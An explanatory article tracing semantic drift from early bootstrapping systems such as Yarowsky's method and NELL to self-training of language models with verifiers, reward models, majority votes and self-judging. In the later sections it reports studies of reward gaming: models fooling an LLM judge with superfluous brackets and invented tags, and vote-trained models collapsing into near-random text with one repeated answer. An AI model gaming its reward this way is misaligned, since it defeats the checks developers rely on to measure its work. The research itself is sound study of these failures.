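Language researchers in the 1990s and 2000s ran self-training loops without a check that stays correct in every round, such as the rules of Go or the Python interpreter. They wanted large labelled collections, such as lists of cities, or sentences sorted by the meaning of an ambiguous word, but labelling by hand was slow. So they wrote programs that used a few chosen examples, called seeds, to label more text, then learned from the new labels and repeated the process. They called this *bootstrapping*. The collections often grew quickly and then filled with items unrelated to the seeds, which researchers later named *semantic drift*.

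These programs did not write anything new. They sorted words and sentences that people had already written, which makes their mistakes easy to count.

### Two senses of "plant"

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a loop for identifying which sense an ambiguous word has in each sentence. The main example uses 7,538 occurrences of "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory.

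1. **Choose seeds.** A person picks one telltale word for each sense, here "life" and "manufacturing". The program labels the 82 occurrences that appear with "life" as living things and the 106 that appear with "manufacturing" as factories. The other 98% have no label yet.
2. **Learn new clues.** The program finds other nearby words that separate the two labelled groups, such as "animal" and "equipment". It ranks them by the logarithm of P(one sense | clue) / P(other sense | clue).
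3. **Label more sentences.** It applies the ranked list to every occurrence, using only the strongest clue in each sentence, and keeps the labels whose probability is above a threshold.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

A second kind of evidence comes from the surrounding document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, an ambiguous word that occurred more than once in a document had that document's main sense 99.8% of the time. So if the program has labelled several occurrences of "plant" in an article as living things, it can give the rest the same label and correct any it had labelled as factories. This *one-sense-per-discourse* rule covers only about half of all occurrences, because the rest are in documents where the word appears only once.

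Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words. It chose the right sense 90.6% of the time on average with two seed words each, and 94.8% with seeds from dictionary definitions. Applying the document rule once at the end raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.1%, and applying it in every round raised it to 96.5%. A program trained on hand-labelled sentences scored 96.1% without the document rule. The best bootstrapped result without that rule was 95.5%, so hand labels still gave a slight advantage.

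For some words, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of seeds. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or a drink, the two-word seeds gave 59.6% accuracy, far below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common sense. Dictionary seeds gave 95.8%.

Yarowsky's loop can undo its own mistakes, because a sentence returns to the unlabelled pool if the probability of its label falls below the threshold. Yarowsky found that a strong clue could still become firmly tied to the wrong sense, and tried to correct this by widening the window of nearby words and randomly varying the threshold. The task also limits drift, since every occurrence of "plant" has one of two senses and the loop doesn't add new words to a collection.

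### Words find patterns and patterns find words

A program that compiles a dictionary has no such protection, since it may add any phrase in the corpus. Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, built lists of words together with the patterns that pick them out, such as "offices in X". They called the method *mutual bootstrapping*. In each round, the program scores every pattern by

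(F/N) × log₂ F

N is the number of different phrases the pattern extracts, and F is the number of those already in the dictionary. The first factor favours reliable patterns and the second favours productive ones. The program takes the highest-scoring new pattern, adds every phrase that pattern extracts to the dictionary, and scores the patterns again.

Riloff and Jones ran this on 1,500 news articles about terrorism, mostly from Latin America, with ten location seeds, including "Bolivia", "city" and "region". The first five rounds are shown below, with scores calculated from the formula.

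| Pattern chosen | F of N | Score | New dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| headquartered in X | 3 of 4 | 1.19 | San Miguel, Chapare region, San Miguel city |
| gripped X | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | none |
| downed in X | 3 of 6 | 0.79 | area, Usulutan region, Soyapango |
| to occupy X | 4 of 6 | 1.33 | small country, this northern area, San Sebastian neighborhood, private property |
| shot in X | 5 of 12 | 0.97 | Jauja, central square, head, back, left side and five others |

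The pattern "shot in X" extracts towns, but also "head", "back" and "left side". Once the fifth round adds these three phrases to the dictionary as locations, they count as evidence for choosing the next pattern. Suppose the corpus also contains "a blow to the X", which extracts the same three phrases along with "chest" and "arm". Before the fifth round, none of its five phrases is in the dictionary, so there is no evidence for choosing it. Afterwards, three of them are (F = 3), and its score is 0.95, almost the same as that of "shot in X". If the program chooses it, "chest" and "arm" become locations too. Riloff and Jones write that "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary".

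Their remedy was to add an outer loop. After each run of mutual bootstrapping, the program keeps only the five new phrases extracted by the most patterns, discards everything else, and starts again from the enlarged seed list. One ambiguous pattern might extract "head" by mistake, but several patterns should extract a real town.

The outer loop slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it. For company names on web pages, 78% of the entries were correct after ten iterations and 46% after fifty. The later entries were worse than this cumulative figure suggests, since only nine of the 43 phrases the program added between the fortieth and fiftieth iterations were companies. Accuracy was higher for locations on web pages, at 76% after fifty iterations. For weapons in the terrorism articles, about half of the entries were correct, compared with 17% and 36% with other methods in earlier work.

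### Competing categories and a filter inside the loop

James Curran and two colleagues proposed a stricter remedy in 2007, *mutual exclusion bootstrapping*, which grows many categories at once and allows each word and each pattern to belong to only one. If the pattern "shot in X" is selected for both locations and body parts in the same round, the program discards it. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) reports that 78% of the first 50 words in each category were correct in the best earlier experiment with single words. Some categories, called *stop classes*, are included only to absorb words known to cause trouble. Across ten random orderings of the categories, stop classes raised average accuracy from 69% to 75%.

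The method assumes that each word belongs to only one category, which Murphy and Curran acknowledge is false. "French", for example, is both a nationality and a language. The method can discard good patterns because the words they extract are ambiguous. It worked well for narrow categories of common nouns, such as animals, and poorly for vague ones, such as cognition. People also have to know in advance which stop classes a task needs.

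McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, started from a weighted version of this method. They used it to extract ten categories of biomedical terms, such as drugs and mutations, from 16 million article abstracts. Each category had five seeds and gained five terms per round for 200 rounds. The choice of seeds also affected accuracy here. Across ten different sets of correct seeds, 79% to 94% of the first 100 terms were correct.

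They used this sensitivity in a method called *bagging*. The program first runs from the hand-picked seeds. It then draws 50 random sets of seeds from the first 500 terms of that run, favouring those near the top, and runs again from each set. Terms that appear in more of the resulting lists rank higher. Some of the random seeds are wrong, but different runs drift in different directions, so the same mistake is less likely to appear in many lists.

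The second remedy looks for drift directly. For each candidate term t, the program computes

drift(t) = (average similarity of t to the first 100 terms) / (average similarity of t to the last 5 terms)

where two terms are similar if they appear in similar contexts. It rejects t if the ratio is below 0.2. If a list of women's first names has recently acquired "Iris" and "Rose", then "tulip" resembles the latest entries far more than the earliest ones. The table gives the percentage of correct terms at different stages.

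| Method | Terms 1–200 | Terms 401–600 | Terms 801–1,000 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked seeds | 90.3 | 82.3 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Bagging | 92.9 | 80.7 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Similarity filter after the loop | 90.2 | 82.3 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Similarity filter inside the loop | 90.5 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 82.8 |

McIntosh and Curran found no improvement when they applied the same filter to the finished lists. It removed many wrong terms, but other wrong terms from further down moved up to replace them. Inside the loop, the filter removed wrong terms before they could bring in new patterns and, through those, more wrong terms. The improvement was largest where drift had been worst. Among the last 200 terms on the mutation list, the share that were correct rose from 33% to 92%. The researchers tuned the 0.2 threshold on this task, which may overstate the improvement, though the filter also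 helped on average across the ten other sets of seeds.

### NELL

The most ambitious of these systems was NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes how NELL was given 123 categories and 55 relations (such as which athlete plays for which team), each with 10 to 15 seed examples. Four learners proposed new facts. The first used patterns in sentences, the second lists and tables on web pages, the third the form of the words, and the fourth rules inferred from facts NELL had already accepted.

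NELL added a fact to its collection if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several learners proposed it with less confidence. It also rejected facts that put a word into two incompatible categories or gave a relation the wrong kind of argument, such as a city in place of an athlete. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) presents a comparison over ten iterations in which learners linked by constraints of this kind did much better than separate ones.

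| Share of extracted items that were correct | Sentence patterns alone | Web page structure alone | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 41% | 59% | 90% |
| Relations | 69% | 91% | 95% |

After 67 days, NELL had accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues had people check samples of these facts and estimated that 74% were correct. The estimate fell from 90% for the first third of the run to 71% for the second and 57% for the last. Each of these three estimates is based on 100 sampled facts and could be off by 6 to 10 points, but the decline is too large to be chance. By these estimates, about half of NELL's errors came from the last third of the run.

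Carlson and colleagues attribute the decline partly to NELL learning the easiest facts first, which would have made later ones less accurate even without feedback, and partly to mistakes that led it to learn further mistakes. The decline varied widely between categories. In samples of 25, record labels were 100% correct throughout, while card games went from 40% to 20% to 0%. Web spam from online casinos had got into the card game category, and NELL added 2,472 entries to it in the last third, more than twice as many as in the first two thirds together.

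NELL's best-known error was classifying "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It then added "files" to the category, because people delete both cookies and files. Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010) quotes Tom Mitchell, who led the project, as saying that this "started this whole avalanche of mistakes". Carlson and colleagues trace a similar case step by step. Because "cookies" was already listed as a baked good, the pattern learner picked up "X are enabled in", which extracted "persistent cookies". The word-form learner also supported the phrase because it ends in "cookies". NELL accepted it because both learners supported it, though they had made the same mistake for related reasons.

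Agreement between learners is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If two learners each make a particular error 10% of the time, they both make it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they make it on the same occasions. The same problem could arise within NELL's pattern learner. It assigned a probability of 1 − 0.5^c to a phrase extracted by c accepted patterns, so four patterns gave 0.94, enough for acceptance without any other learner. But if NELL had learned all four patterns from one mistaken entry, the formula counted that one mistake as four independent pieces of evidence.

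This version of NELL also never withdrew a fact once it had accepted it, whereas Yarowsky's program could return a doubtful sentence to the pool. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people began correcting NELL's facts at the hundredth iteration, spending about five minutes on each category or relation after every ten iterations. A quarter of the categories and relations needed major correction, which people could do quickly by deleting everything extracted after a certain iteration. The estimated share of correct facts had fallen from 90% to 71%, but it was back at 87% by October 2010. Deleting errors immediately raises that share, so the recovery does not show that NELL had become better at reading.

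NELL's list of emotions drifted far before anyone stepped in. It began with "shame", "guilt" and "regret", which NELL found with patterns such as "tears of X". By the hundredth iteration the list had 2,636 entries, and the latest included "policy relevance" and "full support". The patterns by then included "other countries have expressed X". Each step was small, because a pattern like this also fits real emotions such as sorrow.

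### Why the seeds stop mattering

Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008), in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*, proved that one simplified bootstrapping loop ends with the same ranking whatever its seeds. In their example of drift, the tourist sites "Geneva" and "Bali" lead to general patterns such as "pictures", which lead to "Britney Spears". To illustrate the calculation, the table gives the matrix M for a small invented corpus, showing how often each name occurs in each pattern.

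| Pattern | Geneva | Bali | Britney Spears |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotels in X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| pictures of X | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| songs by X | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Geneva is the only seed, with a score of 1. In each round, a pattern's score is the sum of its names' scores, each multiplied by the count in the table. "Hotels in" gets 2, "pictures of" gets 1 and "songs by" gets 0. The names then get new scores from the patterns in the same way. Geneva and Bali each get 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and Britney Spears gets 3 × 1 = 3.

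The two halves of a round combine into a single multiplication by the matrix A = MᵀM, where each entry measures how strongly two names share patterns.

| A | Geneva | Bali | Britney Spears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Bali | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Britney Spears | 3 | 3 | 13 |

After n rounds, the scores are Aⁿ times the seed vector, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking. In the second round, Geneva and Bali each score 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 59, while Britney Spears scores 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 13 × 3 = 69 and now outranks the seed. Starting from Britney Spears instead leads to the same ranking.

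| Britney Spears's share of the total score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: Geneva | 0% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Seed: Britney Spears | 100% | 68% | 58% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

The limit comes from the *eigenvectors* of A, the vectors that A stretches without turning. Multiplying (1, 1, 2) by A gives exactly 16 times the same vector. For (1, 1, −1) the factor is 7, and for (1, −1, 0) it is 0. The Geneva seed is a mixture of all three:

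(1, 0, 0) = ⅙ (1, 1, 2) + ⅓ (1, 1, −1) + ½ (1, −1, 0)

The first round reduces the third part to zero. In each round the first part grows by a factor of 16 and the second by only 7, so after ten rounds the first has grown about 3,900 times as much as the second. The scores end up in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2. A different seed changes only the starting sizes of the three parts. Komachi and colleagues show that the final proportions are the same for any seeds, provided that shared patterns connect all the words, directly or through other words. HITS, an algorithm for ranking web pages, uses the same calculation, and search researchers had already noticed that the dominant topic could crowd out the one a user had asked about.

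The *regularized Laplacian* keeps the seed in the calculation permanently. Each name's score must satisfy

score(i) = seed(i) + β Σⱼ A(i, j) · [score(j) − score(i)]

so neighbours pull a score towards their own, while the seed value never drops out. In matrix form, the scores are (I + βL)⁻¹ times the seed vector. I is the identity matrix, and L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of A. With β = 0.1 and Geneva as the seed, the scores g, b and s of the three names satisfy

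1.8g − 0.5b − 0.3s = 1
−0.5g + 1.8b − 0.3s = 0
−0.3g − 0.3b + 1.6s = 0

Adding the three equations gives g + b + s = 1. The third equation then becomes 1.9s = 0.3, so s is 0.16. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2.3(g − b) = 1, and so g is 0.64 and b is 0.20. Bali now ranks above Britney Spears, as it should in a list of tourist sites. A larger β brings the scores closer together, but in this example it never reverses their order. (Komachi and colleagues also rescale L, a step left out here.)

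They tested the methods on the word "bank". They used each test sentence in turn as the only seed and gave it the most common sense among the highest-scoring labelled sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences labelled correctly. Espresso is the bootstrapping program they had simplified, and its filter passes on only the best words and patterns in each round.

| Method | Most common sense | Other senses |
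|---|---|---|
| Simplified loop, run to the end | 100 | 0 |
| Loop with Espresso's filter, run to the end | 100 | 30.2 |
| Loop with Espresso's filter, stopped after round seven | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 |

From the ninth round on, the simplified loop assigned the most frequent sense to every sentence, whatever the seed. Across all the nouns in the test set, the filtered loop scored 46.9% when run to the end and 66.5% when stopped at the best round, while the Laplacian scored 67.1%. Stopping early therefore works about as well as the Laplacian, but it requires knowing when to stop, and Komachi and colleagues found the best round by looking at the results.

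### What applies to generative models

The feedback behind semantic drift occurs only when the filter depends on the loop's earlier output. Adding "head" to a dictionary changes which patterns the system accepts, whereas an answer key for school mathematics is the same in every round. An error in one round of STaR can make the model worse at solving problems, but it cannot make a wrong final answer pass in the next. The risk returns when the filter is a model's own judgement or majority vote, as in R-Zero, because votes from a single model share mistakes much as NELL's patterns did.

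The timing of the check should matter for generative models too, because errors have already affected what the loop learns by the time someone cleans up the final output. McIntosh and Curran's similarity ratio resembles the comparison with the base model discussed earlier. A limit on the distance between one round and the next would let "tulip" through because it is close to the latest entries, but a comparison with the first hundred terms catches it.

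The eigenvector theorem does not apply directly to a model trained on its own outputs. It requires a fixed matrix in which every word can pass score to every other. Exact filtering of a model's outputs is also a repeated multiplication, but by a diagonal matrix, so no score passes from one output to another. In a real network, shared parameters link the outputs, but these links change with every update. Different starting points can also lead to different results, as Barzilai and colleagues showed with their example of two successive choices.

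Some of the old errors also arose because the programs treated each word as a string with one meaning. NELL could not tell browser cookies from baked ones, which a modern language model does easily from context. Such a model also starts from a vast amount of human text instead of a dozen examples per category. But bootstrapping programs could only choose among existing phrases, and even the strangest phrase NELL listed as an emotion came from text a person had written. A generative model adds its own sentences to the material it learns from, so the original corpus does not limit how far it can drift.

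The Laplacian's remedy for drift has rough counterparts in penalties that tie a model to a fixed reference and in training sets that keep some human data. It had little downside for Komachi and colleagues, who wanted their list to stay limited to tourist sites. The downside is greater for developers who use self-training to make a model solve harder problems, because they want the model to move away from where it started.

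## When the filter is wrong or is the model itself

NELL's mistakes multiplied because its earlier output helped determine what it accepted next. Filters for language models range from programs that the model cannot influence to the model's own judgment of its output. The table lists six, starting with the most independent of the model.

| Filter | Wrong outputs that pass | Effect of many rounds |
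|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Valid proofs of a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended | The checker stays the same, and so do the faulty statements |
| Unit tests | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | The same wrong programs keep passing |
| Answer key | Right answers reached by bad reasoning, and answers that match a mistake in the key | The same errors keep passing |
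| Learned reward model | Outputs with features that the reward model overrates | Scores become less reliable as the model moves away from the outputs the reward model learned from |
| Majority vote | The model's most common wrong answers | Each vote makes the winning answer more common |
| The model's own judgement | Mistakes the model cannot recognise | Writer and judge share mistakes and change together |

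He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that external checks are the better basis for long training runs, because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. But a fixed filter can also have flaws that persist throughout training. One system they describe learns to integrate formulas, and its verifier compares numerical values at a sample of points, so a wrong formula passes if it agrees at those points.

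### How an accepted flaw spreads

Suppose a base model solves a programming problem correctly 30% of the time. Another 5% of its programs contain a flaw that the filter misses, and the filter rejects the remaining 65%. The loop uses exact reward weighting with β = 1. One version of the filter gives every accepted program a reward of 1. The other gives correct programs 1 and the flawed programs it accepts 1.2, perhaps because they look tidier.

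| Round | Right, equal rewards | Flawed, equal rewards | Right, flaw scores higher | Flawed, flaw scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 51% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 11% | 65% | 16% |
| 4 | 83% | 14% | 71% | 26% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 10% | 90% |

When correct and flawed programs earn equal rewards, the share of flawed programs almost triples and then stops growing, because correct programs stay six times as common. A pass/fail filter would reach the same final shares in one round.

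Because flawed programs earn a higher reward, their ratio to correct programs grows by about 22% every round. For four rounds this has little effect on the share of correct programs, because both kinds are replacing programs that the filter rejects. Then the share of correct programs starts to fall, and flawed programs outnumber them in round nine. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress. The filter in this example is completely independent of the model, yet scoring one kind of wrong output slightly above the correct one is enough to cause the decline.

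### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The example follows only one problem, but in a real model problems share parameters, which can make a filter's mistakes much less harmful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in their training sets with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once 50% were wrong.

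*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how training can work despite so many errors. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from a batch of problems and applies the sum. Changes from correct labels tend to point in a common direction, so their sum grows roughly in proportion to the batch size. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size. Going from 64 problems to 256 makes the useful part about four times as large and the random part twice as large. If each right-or-wrong label flips at random with probability ε, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size but keeps its direction.

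Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping labels on the same set of responses, either at random or by a rule that chose the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. They measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. With about 20% of the labels flipped at random, the estimated cosine was 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). With the same share flipped by the rule, it was 0.29. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

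Mistakes are therefore dangerous when they favour the same kind of output on every problem. A reward model from other work had a cosine of 0.98, so its shared preferences barely misdirect a single step. But even a small preference can come to dominate the outputs if training repeats it often enough, as the worked example shows.

### Convergence to the verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) proves a general version of this pattern for linear regression. The model predicts a number y from inputs x using coefficients θ. In each round, it generates new values of y, and a verifier accepts those within a certain margin of the verifier's own prediction. The model then refits θ to only the accepted values.

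One round can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat wrong. Discarding outlying values reduces the random error left over from a small original dataset, and this can outweigh the bias that the verifier introduces. Over many rounds the bias wins. If θ_c stands for the verifier's own coefficients and θ_k for the model's after k rounds, then

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

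for some ρ between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, and the model then converges to the verifier's coefficients, whatever the true ones are. A stricter verifier only gets it there faster.

For example, suppose the true value of a coefficient is 2.0, the verifier's value is 2.3, and the model starts at 1.5. If each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's value, the model moves through 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.25. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first round, stays at 0.1 in the second, and then rises towards 0.3. If the verifier had been off by more than 0.5, the loop would eventually have made the model worse than it was at the start.

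Yi and colleagues also ran the loop on images of handwritten digits. The generator had learned from only 500 real images and the verifier from up to 60,000. Each round kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic. With the best verifier, the generator's error score fell to 21.2 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a third experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and the filter kept those that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off. This supports the predicted plateau but does not test whether a model converges to a mistaken verifier, because the filter and the final test used the same kind of reference.

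*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies when an exact verifier helps. The verifier compares each generated value with the truth and accepts it if the error is at most δ. A smaller δ makes the accepted values more accurate but leaves fewer to learn from. When training updates only some of the coefficients, reducing δ can first lower the prediction error and then raise it.

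In the same analysis, some randomness in the generated values also helps. Without it, the verifier mostly accepts values for inputs that the model already predicts well, so the model learns little from them. If the noise has size σ, the verifier's tolerance δ is smaller than σ, and training updates every coefficient, then training multiplies the leading part of the squared error inherited from the original model by roughly (δ/σ)⁴. A tolerance of half the noise size cuts that part to about a sixteenth, provided enough samples pass. Over repeated rounds, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each time if the tolerance is tight enough, but a loose tolerance cannot remove it quickly.

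Both analyses assume that one true set of coefficients exists, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for natural language. Both verifiers also check the entire output, since it is a single number, whereas an answer key covers only the final answer and not the working. The most important limitation is probably that these verifiers accept only values close to a fixed target, whereas a language model judge can give top marks to text unlike anything it would write itself. A loop may then converge to text whose flaws the judge fails to detect, which is worse than converging to the judge's knowledge.

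### Repairing a learned reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to get high scores from it. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality people care about falls. Iterated RLHF is meant to prevent this by collecting new comparisons of the latest language model's outputs and retraining the reward model each round.

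Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers and supplied the "true" score. In the first round, this score collapsed once the language model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances, as long as each round had restarted from the original fine-tuned model.

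The researchers compared three design choices.

- **Comparison data.** Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.
- **Starting point.** Restarting the language model from its original fine-tuned version was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest version, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not catch up.
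- **Combining reward models.** Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked about as well as using the newest. With larger reward models, some combinations came close to the results from pooling the data.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whichever choices the researchers made.

Restarting protects the model more here than in STaR, because the latest model's outputs are used for comparison, not imitation. The restarted model is also scored by a reward model newly trained to penalize its predecessor's tricks. This correction requires new information from the labeller in every round. Since the labeller was a model, the experiment shows that the loop can approach a better filter, but not that it approaches human preferences.

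Moving the starting point can also help. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, keeping one reward model fixed and periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest model. With resets, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time according to a stronger reward model, compared with 62% without resets. Weakening the penalty instead did not give the same benefit. The two experiments differ in task, training algorithm and model, so it is unclear why continuing from the latest model helped in one and failed in the other.

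### Training on majority votes

A majority vote, as used in R-Zero, needs no labeller because it rewards every response that gives the model's most common answer. Reward weighting then raises that answer's share every round, whether or not it is correct, and He and colleagues prove that the share converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning. In the programming example, a vote among the programs' outputs could do better than either version of the flawed filter. If the rejected 65% of programs gave many different outputs, the correct output, with a 30% share, would win every vote and eventually replace the flaw too. But if 35% of the programs shared one wrong output, voting would drive the correct output's share towards zero.

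Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 32 responses per problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, training on votes matched the best results of training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with the answer key, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the rewards and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which wins the vote because all the responses agree.

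The early gains are harder to explain than the collapse, because a vote on one problem can only reinforce the answer that is already most common. The improvement must come from training on other problems. Wilson et al. tested another Qwen model on 66 difficult problems where its most common answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on votes, the most common answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He et al. used a model's confidence as the reward and trained it on single problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, but its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right.

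Voting errors largely cancel at first. Wilson and colleagues measured them over nine steps and found that they accumulated slightly faster than purely random errors would, though much more slowly than the useful part of the updates. But giving the same answer to every problem is an error that all problems share, so nothing cancels it once it becomes common. Nobody has yet followed the errors from the first steps to a collapse, so this link between the two findings is only plausible.

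Other signals drawn from the model itself also fail in the end. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues compared five of them. Performance declined gradually when they rewarded agreement with the majority vote or a measure called self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rahman and colleagues found that majority votes helped only models with extra mathematical training, while rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every case. Voting worked for a small Llama model once they had fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, especially after further pretraining on mathematical text.

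Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. Stopping early works if the developer keeps a few labelled problems to detect when performance peaks, and 1% of the DAPO set was enough. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Taking the votes from the frozen base model, rather than the model in training, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Frozen votes cannot drift towards a single answer, so this filter ranks higher for independence.

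Wilson and colleagues view frozen votes less favourably. They found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as current ones, but the resulting updates contained much less of the improvement that correct labels would give. They measured the direction of individual updates early in training, while Shafayat and colleagues tracked accuracy over a long run. Both findings can be right if the model learns more from fresh votes at first and frozen votes are safer later.

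### The model as its own judge

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which judge their own responses and train on the resulting preferences. Because the same network writes and judges the responses, each round changes how it does both. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Training on this reward quickly sharpens the model's distribution. With exact reward weighting and β = 1, a response that starts out six times as probable as another is 36 times as probable after one round and about 1,300 times as probable after two.

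A separate judge can fail too, even when it is given the right answer. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems. Training with an answer key and no penalty raised this to 72.9%. They then replaced the answer key with a judge, a copy of the Qwen model from before training, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell to 1.9%. In these experiments, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. Adding a KL penalty to training with the judge gave 55.5%, and adding the penalty on the size of the gradient instead gave 67.8%. These are single runs, but the gap between 72.9% and 1.9% is too large for chance to explain.

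Huang and colleagues cite this kind of exploitation and the limits of a judge's own ability as reasons for using hints instead of a judge in *G-Zero*.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own outputs mostly left its traits unchanged or made them fade. When a trait did grow under ordinary fine-tuning, the text tended to be incoherent, and changing the random seed generally removed the growth. Under continual preference training, a trait could grow while the text stayed fairly coherent, but this growth disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Self-generated data alone therefore amplifies a trait only weakly compared with a filter that rewards the same trait every round.

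### The direction of departure

A long loop moves a model away from its demonstrators and towards whatever its filter scores highest. In the programming example with equal rewards, the base model fixes the final ratio of right to flawed programs at six to one. If the filter scores flawed programs higher, the base model affects only the timing. Had flawed programs started at 0.5% instead of 5%, they would have overtaken the right ones in round 21 instead of round nine. The seeds in Komachi and colleagues' bootstrapping loop lost their influence in a similar way.

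Even when people are the filter, a model trained on their comparisons moves towards what they approve of, which can differ from what they would write themselves. Loops that stall early, as many self-judging loops do, may never get close to the output the filter scores highest. Developers can stop other loops near peak quality, but they need a check other than the filter to find that point, because the filter's score is still rising when quality begins to fall.

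Limiting how far a model can move from the base model does not control the direction it moves in either. In the example, a limit of 1.2 nats is just large enough to allow a model that always writes correct programs, but it also allows one that writes the flawed program 62% of the time.

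## What changes when the filter does not check it

For the baker's problem, the filter checks only whether the answer is 22. Everything else can vary freely, including the solution's layout, language, tone and apparent confidence, and the model's knowledge of subjects other than arithmetic. If an unchecked feature is equally common in solutions that pass and solutions that fail, exact filtering does not change its frequency. In real training loops, the frequency of unchecked features still changes because finite samples miss rare outputs, some features happen to correlate with passing, and a model can pick up traits from another model's text that are not visible in that text.

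### Refitting a model to its own samples

Sampling loss is easiest to study without a filter. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *model collapse* for what happens when each model learns from its predecessor's output. At first the models lose rare outcomes. Later their output converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety.

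Shumailov and colleagues' simplest example starts with a bell curve. Each round fits a new bell curve to the mean and variance of n numbers drawn from the previous one. They prove that the spread eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit.

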